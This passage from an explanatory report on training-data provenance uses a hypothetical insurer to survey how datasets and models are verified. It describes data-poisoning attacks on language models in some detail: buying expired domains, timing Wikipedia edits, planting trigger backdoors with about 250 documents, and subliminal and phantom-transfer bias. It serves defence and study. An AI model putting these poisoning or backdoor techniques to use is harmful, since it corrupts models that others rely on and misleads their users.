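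An append-only record can conflict with a duty to delete data, and the agencies concede that organisations may need to remove old material from their records. The insurer can reduce the conflict by logging only hashes and storing the letters elsewhere. When a customer objects, the insurer deletes her letter and the random value used in its hash, and the log still works.

### Buying the pages behind a dataset

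The insurer can compute baseline hashes for its own letters at any time. But before it first downloads dataset C, someone who bought a lapsed domain may already have replaced the content the publisher saw there, an attack researchers call split-view poisoning.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten image datasets an attacker could buy in this way. In May and again in August 2022, they looked up every domain from each of two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar. The table shows six of the datasets.

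| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Minimum share buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images. The often-quoted $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

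Altering a very small share of a dataset can be enough to corrupt a model trained on it. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model that matches pictures with text. They left the captions alone because an attacker who buys a domain that hosts some of the images can't change the captions. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter mark a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

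The researchers also checked whether anyone still downloaded these datasets from the original links. They bought six expired domains for each dataset, answered every request with a "not found" message and logged the visitors. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In CC-3M, they looked for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed, and found one, owned by a domain trader showing advertisements. They also searched only a sample of the altered domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. These results are reassuring for two datasets in 2022, but they do not cover the other datasets or later years.

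### Hashes for web content, and their false alarms

The publisher of a list of image links can prevent split-view poisoning by hashing each picture when first collecting it and publishing the hash next to the link. The user's download program then hashes the file it receives from that link and discards it if the hashes differ. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain would need a poisoned picture with the same SHA-256 hash as the original, which nobody knows how to make.

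A hash detects changes only to the data it covers, so the publisher of an image dataset has to hash the images themselves. LAION released hashes for some of its datasets, but they covered each image's web address and caption. An attacker could have replaced the image at that address without changing the hash.

The main drawback is that a strict hash check also discards images that websites have resized, cropped, saved in a new format or replaced with a sharper copy for ordinary reasons. Carlini and colleagues compared an original 2018 download of CC-3M with what the same links returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million.

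Hardly any of these mismatches would indicate an attack. If someone had spent $1,000 on CC-3M's lapsed domains, they would have controlled about 2,600 images, so only about one mismatch in 700 would have come from the attacker. The download program keeps out the attacker's images by discarding every mismatch, but the user loses most of the dataset to exclude a fraction of a percent of it.

A perceptual hash is less strict. It gives similar values for pictures that look alike, so a resized copy would pass. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. But an attacker can alter a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the method mainly catches accidental changes.

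Carlini and colleagues told the publishers what they had found. A later revision of their paper lists six datasets that had added SHA-256 hashes of the images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION's five-billion-image collection. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. But three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

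Publishing hashes helps only users whose software checks them. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had hashes, but when the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one of the six checked them.

They also propose public logs of each dataset's links, captions and hashes, similar to the logs that help expose false website certificates. Such a log would prevent a dishonest or hacked publisher from secretly giving the insurer one version of dataset C and everyone else another.

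### What the insurer can check in dataset C

If the publisher of C supplies a hash for each page, the insurer should turn on the hash check and expect to lose data. About 1.7 million of the links worked on 4 May. At CC-3M's rate, about 650,000 of those pages would still match their hashes. A newer list might lose less, but not necessarily much less, since 175 million of the 408 million images in LAION-400M had changed noticeably within about five months of release.

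If the publisher supplies no hashes, the insurer's first baseline is its own download from 3 February. Hashing those pages lets the insurer detect tampering in its own storage. It doesn't help if an attacker bought one of the domains in January, because the insurer would have hashed the attacker's page.

The insurer can also use the February hashes to sort the May download. Pages that haven't changed can keep their February clearance. For the rest, the insurer can check whether the domain has a new owner, a test Carlini and colleagues used to look for past attacks. It should leave out a changed page if the domain has a new owner, unless someone can explain both changes. A changed page with the same owner can go through the ordinary review, though the owner could still have sold access or lost control of the site.

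Web pages will probably cause even more false alarms than pictures, because many show the date, a new advertisement or a visitor count. The insurer could remove menus and advertisements and hash only the article text. This is safe only if the training program also reads the stripped version. Otherwise, an attacker can put the poison in the parts that the hash ignores.

Data taken straight from a web crawler has no publisher's original to compare it with. The NSA and its partners suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites. They advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks to avoid web-crawled datasets until better safeguards exist. This advice may well apply to a small data team at an insurer.

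### Edits timed to reach a snapshot

Some publishers distribute a complete copy of their content instead of a list of links. Wikipedia, a source for many language datasets, does this twice a month. Its volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but an attacker who edits a page just before the copying program reaches it can get false text into the copy. This is called front-running poisoning.

Carlini and colleagues showed that the timing is predictable. The program copies articles in a fixed order and at a fairly steady speed, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach an article from the previous snapshot:

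expected time = start of this snapshot + (time of the article's last copy − start of the last snapshot)

The estimate was usually right to within about 30 minutes. The researchers also found that about 32% of reversals in 18 months of edits took more than an hour. Combining these figures, they estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves. Limits on how fast one person can edit would probably keep a real attacker well below these levels.

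A hash does not help here because the false text is already in the official snapshot, so every user who checks the published hash will find that it matches. The publisher has to make the attack harder before it computes the hash. It could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take about two and a half hours on average to detect vandalism, so the researchers estimate that this would protect 89.5% of the articles. Or the publisher could wait before releasing the snapshot and apply corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day would remove 90% of the vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

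Wikipedia's operator acknowledged the problem. Neither defence would catch an edit that looks correct to a human editor and affects only a model.

### Linking a model to its data

Proving that the insurer's 340,000 letters haven't changed since March doesn't prove what version 1 was trained on. The insurer could sign the hash of the permitted letters, secretly train on dataset B as well, and publish the hash and the model together. To rule this out, someone has to observe the training run and produce an attestation, a signed statement that a particular step used particular inputs and gave particular outputs.

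*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) makes the platform that runs the training responsible for recording and signing it. A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and some settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, then hashes the inputs and outputs. It signs a record linking them with in-toto, an open framework for attesting steps in a software supply chain. It also issues a signed AI bill of materials in CycloneDX format. Anyone with the platform's public key can check both signatures.

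The developer can't run their own code, because that code could falsify the record. This makes the observer more trustworthy but the platform much less useful. The platform currently supports only classification and regression on tables and images, using one software library, so the insurer couldn't train its letter-sorting model there without changes.

Creating the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The tests used one small computer, and larger datasets would take longer to hash. Vandendriessche and colleagues write that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes, but their security evaluation reasons through a list of threats and defences and doesn't report how many attacks were tried or detected. They acknowledge that the platform would not catch a well-formed dataset with poisoned contents.

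*TAIBOM* proposes that each supplier sign the hash of the dataset, training program or model parameters it provides. Further signed records link each model to the data and code behind it. If someone swaps the training file or edits the finished model, its hash no longer matches the signed one. The paper compares TAIBOM's features with those of SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards in four scenarios, including data poisoning, but reports no measurements.

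The chain also depends on honest statements about training. If the insurer signs a record that version 1 came from A alone, the signatures don't prove that B played no part. If a supplier later discovers that a signed dataset was poisoned, it needs a way to withdraw its signature and warn everyone further along the chain. *TAIBOM* leaves this for future work.

For very large datasets, *TAIBOM* suggests hashing and signing only a sample of the data blocks. This saves time but weakens the check considerably. If the sample is a random 1% of blocks and an attacker alters ten blocks, the chance that the sample misses all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A hash tree covers every block and its owner signs only the root, but a program still has to read all the data once. At one gigabyte per second, reading a petabyte would take one machine more than 11 days, but 100 machines could do it in under three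 hours.

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for monitoring training jobs in secure research environments, where scientists analyse sensitive data such as health records. Small programs run in the same container as the job. They list its software, record which model it loads, and hash the model, the container and the results. The system then signs the record.

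The researchers tried to rebuild recorded software environments at four sites and reported a 98.7% match. Checking the format of a finished record took a median of 47 milliseconds, but this does not measure how much the observers slow down training. Most of the tests concern software and its known security flaws.

The system is weaker on training data. Radanliev and colleagues recommend recording a hash for each version of a dataset, but the training-data field in their cancer registry example contains only a name and an identifier. If someone edited the registry without changing its identifier, the record would look the same. Putting the observers in the same container as the job also makes it easier for a malicious job to interfere with them. *AIBoMGen* reduces this risk by refusing outside code.

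### Replaying a sample of training steps

These systems record the inputs and outputs of a training run. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) checks the steps in between. At each step, its software records a hash of the data batch and a compressed fingerprint of the model's parameters before and after. The fingerprint at the end of one step must match the one at the start of the next, so a trainer can't easily swap in another model halfway through. The software signs the records as a chain and replays a random sample of steps to check whether the declared data and method produce the recorded result.

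If the software replayed each step with probability p and had no other defence, it would miss all of m dishonest steps with probability (1 − p)^m. With p at 1%, a trainer who cheated in one step would have a 99% chance of escaping, compared with 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500. In the experiments, the cheating was spread evenly over the run, and the system caught almost every case large enough to matter as poisoning.

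Liu and Sharma tested models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. They also tried to alter a trained model without changing its fingerprint, and the system detected every meaningful change.

The insurer could use such a record to check whether any letter from B was in the training data, which it can't do with hashes of its files. A checker with only the finished model and the record could test whether the insurer had used a given letter. To confirm a claim that the insurer had left a letter out, the checker would also need the training data. A reworded letter would count as a different letter. The software runs on the trainer's own machine, so its signatures are trustworthy only if the trainer can't alter or imitate the disguised program that makes them. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering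 assumption.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment moves that trust to the processor. It is a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware signs the program's hash with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. An outsider can then check which program is running before trusting its output.

This identifies the program but not the data. To prove that it trained on its 340,000 letters, the insurer would need the program itself to hash the letters as it loaded them and include that hash in its signed output.

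Many protected environments exist only on ordinary processors, which are too slow to train large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise in which the protected processor holds and updates the model, while an unprotected graphics processor does the heavy calculations. The protected processor recomputes a random sample of the results to detect cheating.

Newer graphics processors have built-in protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared training with and without it on eight Nvidia B200 processors, using models of about 41 billion and 43 billion parameters. Protected training was 10–13% slower, entirely because the processors had to encrypt what they sent to one another. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor. They did not time the attestation or test whether the protection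 would withstand an attack.

Vandendriessche and colleagues chose not to require such hardware because it adds cost, ties users to particular chips and has a history of side-channel flaws, which let attackers infer secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes. They suggest adding it later so that developers could run their own code.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. In principle, the insurer could prove that version 1 came from the recorded letters without showing anyone the letters or the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a two-stage system, ZkAudit, that does this. In the first stage, the developer commits to a dataset and a set of parameters, which fixes both without disclosing them, and proves that training on the dataset produced the parameters.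 In the second, auditors can ask for further proofs about either.

The obstacle is computing time, because the proof has to cover every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an old image classifier. Liu and Sharma cite another that takes just under a second per step, but for a model with only 10 million parameters.

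Fine-tuning is more manageable, since developers can train a small add-on and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one training step of 2,048 tokens took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds, depending on the add-on's size. If each step held five of the insurer's letters, one pass through all 340,000 would take 68,000 steps, and proving them would take about 13 days of computing even at the faster rate. A laptop could check the final proof in about a fifth of a second.

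Liang and colleagues reach much larger models by proving only how well a finished model predicts text. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The main calculations took 41–59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The length of training makes no difference because the proof doesn't cover training, though a buyer who saw "proof of training" in the paper's title could easily think it does.

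Such a proof can still give a clue about the data, because an auditor could use it to run a membership inference test on letters from dataset B. An ordinary result wouldn't show that the insurer had kept B out of the training data.

### What each method takes for granted

All these methods require someone to accept a first snapshot as good. They differ in how much else a checker has to trust.

| Method | Signer | First snapshot | Machine |
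|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or hash tree | No signer, but someone must protect the baseline | Predates any tampering | Hashes the same copy that training reads |
| Signature | Honest, and has kept the key secret | Was correct when signed | Signs only what its owner intends |
| Append-only log | Can't replace the copies that outsiders hold | Entered the log before any tampering | Records every change |
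| Vandendriessche and colleagues | The platform's operator is honest | The upload is what the developer says it is | Developers can't escape the container |
| *TAIBOM* | Every supplier in the chain is honest | Each supplier signed good data | The signing systems are secure |
| Radanliev and colleagues | The research environment protects its key | The identifier refers to unchanged data | The job can't interfere with its observers |
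| Liu and Sharma | The trainer can't extract or misuse the key | The checker has the true starting model | The trainer can't alter the signing program |
| Trusted hardware | The chip's maker is honest | The program hashes the data as it loads | The chip resists attack |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | No trusted signer | The developer committed to the right dataset | The trainer's machine needs no trust, but the proof software must be sound |

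The right choice for the insurer depends on who needs convincing. If its own managers are worried about a careless or dishonest employee, one team can prepare the letters while another runs the training job and holds the signing key. The job would hash the letters as it loaded them, reject any other input and sign that hash together with the hash of the finished model. This needs no special hardware and would have caught the April edits.

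Both teams work for the insurer, which a regulator or the seller of B might not trust at all. To convince them, the insurer would need an outside platform or trusted hardware. For a model this small, it could instead let an outside auditor repeat the fine-tuning from the saved base model and compare the results. Small differences between machines can prevent an exact match, so everyone involved should agree beforehand on how close the two models have to be.

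## Poisoned data that passes integrity checks

If an outside auditor repeats the insurer's fine-tuning with the same base model and the same 340,000 letters, the result should closely match version 1. But if a contractor had marked every claim from one repair shop as routine before the insurer hashed the file in March, the auditor's model would learn the same false rule. Every hash would match and every signature would be valid, because nobody changed the file after March.

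A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that the file was harmless then. The risk to the insurer depends on how much poisoned data an attacker needs and how likely anyone is to notice it.

### How few documents an attacker needs

In earlier experiments, researchers usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Under this assumption, large models are relatively safe because few attackers could plant that many documents.

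Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, meant to plant a simple backdoor that makes the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears.

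The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text, roughly how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. Extra clean data did not protect the largest models, which had trained on more than 20 times as much of it as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

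The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in examples where it complied if the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The models behaved normally without the trigger, even when a prompt contained a similar phrase.

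Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. The study did not test whether the pre-training backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The threshold of 250 may also differ for a model that only sorts letters.

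Still, the result suggests that spot checks are weak. If 250 of the 1,048,576 cleared pages and images from dataset C were poisoned, and the insurer's staff inspected 1,000 at random, they would have about a 79% chance of seeing none of the poisoned ones.

### False medical claims

An attacker may poison data to make a model repeat a falsehood to everyone who asks, rather than to plant a backdoor. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested this on The Pile, a large public collection of training text. They used a language model to write false medical articles, replaced some of the original text with them, and trained models on the result.

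The researchers first poisoned 0.5% or 1% of the tokens, in models of 1.3 billion parameters, and then far less. Replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation required 2,000 articles and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content, according to a passage from the study quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. The effect is modest, and Carew, a physician who summarised the study, gives a P value of 0.038, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. He also notes that the researchers used only one training dataset.

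More worryingly, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that researchers commonly use for medical language models, so a hospital could not have told them apart by their scores. TechSpot reports that rewording the prompts and further training on instructions did not fix the models.

The two studies differ on whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the dataset grows. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which assumes that the attacker needs a constant share of the data. Souly and colleagues found that a constant number of documents is enough. One possible reason is that a rare trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the data, so no clean document contradicts it, whereas accurate pages about vaccines contradict a false claim about them. Neither study tests this explanation.

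*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) states that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health-care AI, whatever the size of the dataset. This claim is well supported for some backdoors, but less so for attempts to change a model's answers in general.

### From a web page to a training set

In both studies, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker on the open web first has to get it through collection and cleaning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would survive this process. They multiplied three probabilities:

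P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Comments appeared on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

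Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But they posted nothing on live websites and counted any page with comments as open to attack. Moderators and spam filters would probably make the task harder. Planting text through advertisements failed completely because the crawler's plain-text copy did not include the text.

They also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, and the models' preferences shifted towards that company. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean conversations then removed much of the effect, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and less than 15% in one with 709 million parameters.

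The insurer can easily block this route by removing comment sections from the pages in C before training. That would not stop an attacker who controls the article itself.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these attacks, a careful reader who found the right document could see that something was wrong with it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case where there may be nothing to see. They called it subliminal learning, and Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated it as follows:

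1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats.
2. They asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the numbers alone.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

Student models often picked the teacher model's favorite animal, though they were trained only on numbers. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that process both images and text.

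The usual condition is that teacher and student start from the same base model. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why this could matter. Let δ be the small change in parameters that gave a teacher its trait, and let J be a table of how strongly each parameter affects each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from those of the base model by about Jδ. If the student starts from the same base model and takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, its parameters change by

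s = ηJᵀJδ

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

δ · s = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student does not move away from the teacher's trait and usually moves a little towards it, whatever the training examples are about. If the student started from a different model, it would have a different J, and the guarantee would not hold.

This argument covers only a single step and a teacher whose parameters have changed. In the cat experiment, only the teacher's instructions changed, and researchers still disagree about how the preference passes to the student. One proposal is that the student learns a fixed shift in its internal calculations that imitates the instructions' effect.

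The result also depends heavily on how the student is trained. After fine-tuning on 25,800 number lists, Feng and colleagues' student named the cat 3% of the time when all its parameters could change, and 87% of the time when only a very small add-on was trained. Other researchers had concluded from such results that subliminal learning was merely a side effect of add-ons. Feng and colleagues disagree, because penalties that keep parameters from changing much had a similar effect, and full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when there was far more data. This is awkward for a company like the insurer, because small add-ons are the cheap way to adapt a large model.

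### A version that crosses between models

An outside attacker might not be able to meet the condition of a shared base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) loosened this condition by replacing the numbers with short answers to ordinary questions. The researchers told the teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which a second model detected any favourable sentiment.

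The preference still passed to students from other model families, although its strength varied. Training on answers from Google's Gemma 3 raised the share of replies that named Reagan as a favourite from zero to 96% in one student but only to 6% in another. The preference also largely survived changes to the training data. GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of its answers after the researchers deleted a random tenth of the training examples, and in 60% after another model paraphrased every example. Unlike the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' study, this attack depended on the share of poisoned data. Two thousand poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000.

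Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and language models could often identify the preference in this poisoned data by reading it. This suggests that Draganov and colleagues go too far in concluding that nobody can filter the poison out, even with full knowledge of the method. Thousands of answers with the same British flavour form a pattern, although a single answer that begins "Oh, love, how dreadful" could come from any source.

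### Why it matters which model wrote the data

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for that pattern across whole datasets. Their method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They compare each answer with the answers that clean models give to the same question:

signature = average of [embedding of the answer − average embedding of the clean answers]

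They then find the 20 terms closest to the signature in a large vocabulary. When the clean answers came from the model that had written the dataset, these terms included a related one for 97% of the true biases, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. When the researchers had to use other models for comparison, they detected only 57% of the biases, and the false-alarm rate rose to 11%.

The gap arises because every model has its own style. Subtracting clean answers from the same model removes that style and leaves the bias, while subtracting another model's answers leaves both. The same bias also appears in different words depending on the model. For the United Kingdom, GPT-4.1's data lay close to "telly" and "bloke", and Gemma's to "Antiques" and "Vintage".

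Knowing which model generated the data therefore helps the insurer in two ways. Suppose a supplier offers 10,000 practice letters written by a language model. If the insurer plans to fine-tune a model from the same family, it should be more cautious about traits that no reader could find in the letters. If it knows the exact model and has the supplier's prompts, it can also generate clean letters for comparison and test any claim that the supplier used no special instructions. The G7's provenance element could hold these details, but an entry containing only "synthetic letters, no personal data" would omit them.

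One limit of this test is that Jürß and Liò used datasets entirely poisoned with a single bias. The test also finds the topic without showing whether the data is for or against it, and it reveals little about bare number lists, which contain no words whose meaning could drift.

A hidden bias towards Britain would hardly matter in the insurer's sorting model. The risk is greater for the assistant that answers claims handlers' questions, because it writes free text and might favour a particular firm.

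### What filters catch

Developers of large models already filter web text, mainly to remove spam and broken pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines whether these filters also remove poisoned text. For three published attacks, the share of poisoned text that survived was always within 6.4 percentage points of the share for comparable clean text, and sometimes higher. A widely used quality classifier accepted 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a real source of poisoned material, but only 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. The classifier rates how well text is written, so false text can score well if it is fluent.

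Filters designed to find poisoned data work much better against familiar attacks. Draganov and colleagues tested two filters on an ordinary backdoor and on their own data. One compared word counts with those in normal data, and the other used a language model to look for suspicious themes and remove the examples that matched.

| Data | Filter | Poisoned examples caught | Clean examples wrongly removed |
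|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | Word counts | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary backdoor | Language model | 100% | 6.0% |
| Phantom transfer | Word counts | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Phantom transfer | Language model | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |

The false-alarm rates for phantom transfer come from a separate clean dataset of short answers. Against this attack, the filters did little better than deleting examples at random, and the language model did worse. Even when the researchers told it the target and the method, it caught no more than 5.8%.

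Filters are still worth running, since many attackers will use the familiar methods, but they also flag clean data. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for captioned pictures and includes a test on unpoisoned data. The filter removed 5–10% of the examples from a single source and 20% of those from a mixture of sources.

Dataset C is also a mixture. A filter with a 20% false-alarm rate that caught all 250 poisoned items among its 1,048,576 pages and images would flag about 210,000 items, of which only one in 840 would be poisoned. People could not review them all, but the insurer might accept discarding a fifth of a web collection unread. It could not do the same with dataset A, where the unusual letters may be the ones the model most needs to learn from.

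### Agreement between independent sources

A second source can reveal errors in the first that no filter would catch. The insurer could ask a second person to label some of the letters without seeing the contractor's labels. If the contractor had mislabelled 200 of the 340,000 letters and the second person checked a random 1%, the sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one false label (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). However, two honest people might disagree on 3% of the letters, which would produce about 100 other disagreements. The insurer would be much more likely to spot the fraud if it sorted the disagreements by repair shop.

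The two sources have to be independent. An attacker can make a claim look widely accepted by posting it in thousands of comment sections, and two websites may both have copied a third. The number of websites that agree is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Alber and colleagues checked a model's answers against a medical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and treatments. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, and its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about one in five warnings was a false alarm. Medicine is unusually well suited to this method because such databases already exist, whereas the insurer has no comparable list of correct decisions about claims letters.

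Abtahi and colleagues suggest comparing models from different vendors, or comparing a model with its earlier versions, and having people investigate any disagreements. They describe the idea as unvalidated and have not assessed its cost. Models trained on the same poisoned web pages could also agree on the wrong answer.

### Choosing suppliers

The alternative is to keep doubtful data out. The NSA and its partners advise organisations to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, an honest supplier could sign it without having noticed the poison.

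Even so, provenance narrows the list of people who could have planted poisoned data. The letters in A came from identifiable customers and passed through a few employees and contractors. The insurer can also use these records to limit how much any one person contributes. If it accepted at most ten letters per customer, someone who needed 250 poisoned letters would have to control 25 accounts, and false accounts are harder to create at an insurer than on a website. The limit would not stop a contractor who handles every letter.

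A trusted supplier can be compromised too. Abtahi and colleagues focus on insiders, such as radiology technicians and records staff, who can add false data as part of their normal jobs. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, someone poisons a medical model at its vendor, and 50 to 200 institutions receive it. They estimate the poisoning could go unnoticed for more than a year. The vendor's signature would be genuine, and its reputation might lead customers to check less.

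The open web has no such supplier to trust. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, provides 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, a large open training collection, and all of those in two others. A developer who excluded it would have very little data left. Replacing it with better sources is more realistic for a narrow task, such as the insurer's letter sorting, which may not need 2 million web links.

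Developers do not always have permission to use well-moderated data, either. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* sorts the parts of The Pile by how easily a stranger could plant misinformation in them. It classes ordinary web pages and video subtitles as vulnerable, and medical abstracts as stable. It also classes Books3, which developers had no right to use, as stable because members moderated the pirate library it came from.

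### Testing the trained model

Some poison becomes visible only in the model's behaviour. Draganov and colleagues audited models after training on phantom transfer data. When they asked direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", a second model flagged the answers as suspicious in every test of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of the tests of a clean one. Direct questions worked much less well when the implanted preference appeared only after a trigger. An automated audit using longer conversations barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, whether or not the preference needed a trigger.

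Audit results also depend on the form of the question. Many of the student models in Feng and colleagues' study answered "Qwen", the name of a language model, when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked to tell a story. An auditor who used only the one-word question would have missed much of the effect.

The insurer's test letters must not share the training data's faults. If the insurer set aside 5,000 letters from A after the contractor had labelled them, version 1 could be marked correct on every letter from the repair shop by repeating the contractor's false labels. The insurer should have someone else label the test set, preferably from letters the contractor never handled.

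The insurer can also take ordinary claim letters, change only the name of the repair shop and see whether the model's answer changes. A few hundred letters would be enough to expose the contractor's rule, but the test would miss a trigger that nobody thought to try, such as an odd phrase in the second paragraph. If the answer changed, the insurer would know that version 1 had learned something about the repair shop, but would still have to find the training letters responsible.

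## Using the records to map risk and trace an incident

If version 1 changes its answer whenever a letter names a particular repair shop, the insurer should check its records before trying anything more elaborate. The lineage graph links version 1 to the 340,000 letters. If the insurer also recorded who labelled each letter, its staff can search for the shop's name, sort the results by labeller and see that one contractor marked them all as routine. The same records also help the insurer decide, before any incident, which dataset to check first.

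### Ranking datasets before training

Chuvakin and Stone expect a data bill of materials and lineage to map risk, but they don't explain how to use the entries to rank risks. They stress that risk depends on what the model is for. In their example, malicious instructions typed into a chatbot are a bigger risk if the chatbot is open to the internet than if only employees can use it. Similarly, an injury letter in the training data matters less for a model that returns only a type of claim than for one that writes free text.

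Suppose the insurer ranks its datasets in June, before it trains version 2. It gives each dataset up to three points each for how sensitive it is, how easily outsiders can tamper with it, how doubtful the permission to use it is, and how many models use it or soon will. The bill of materials supplies most of this information, and the lineage graph supplies the number of models.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B | Dataset C |
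|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ease of tampering by outsiders | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Doubt about permission | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Dependent models, counted up to 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Main risk | Disclosure of sensitive data | Unauthorised training data | Data poisoning |
| First response | Remove personal details | Block until the seller agrees to a new licence | Check hashes and domain owners |

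C comes first, which is sensible because strangers control its pages and four models will depend on it. But B, the only dataset the insurer may not use at all, has a lower total than C. Multiplying the points instead of adding them would make this worse. C would score 36 and A would score 4, while B would score zero because no model uses it. The insurer should therefore treat permission as a requirement and use the points only to rank the datasets that meet it.

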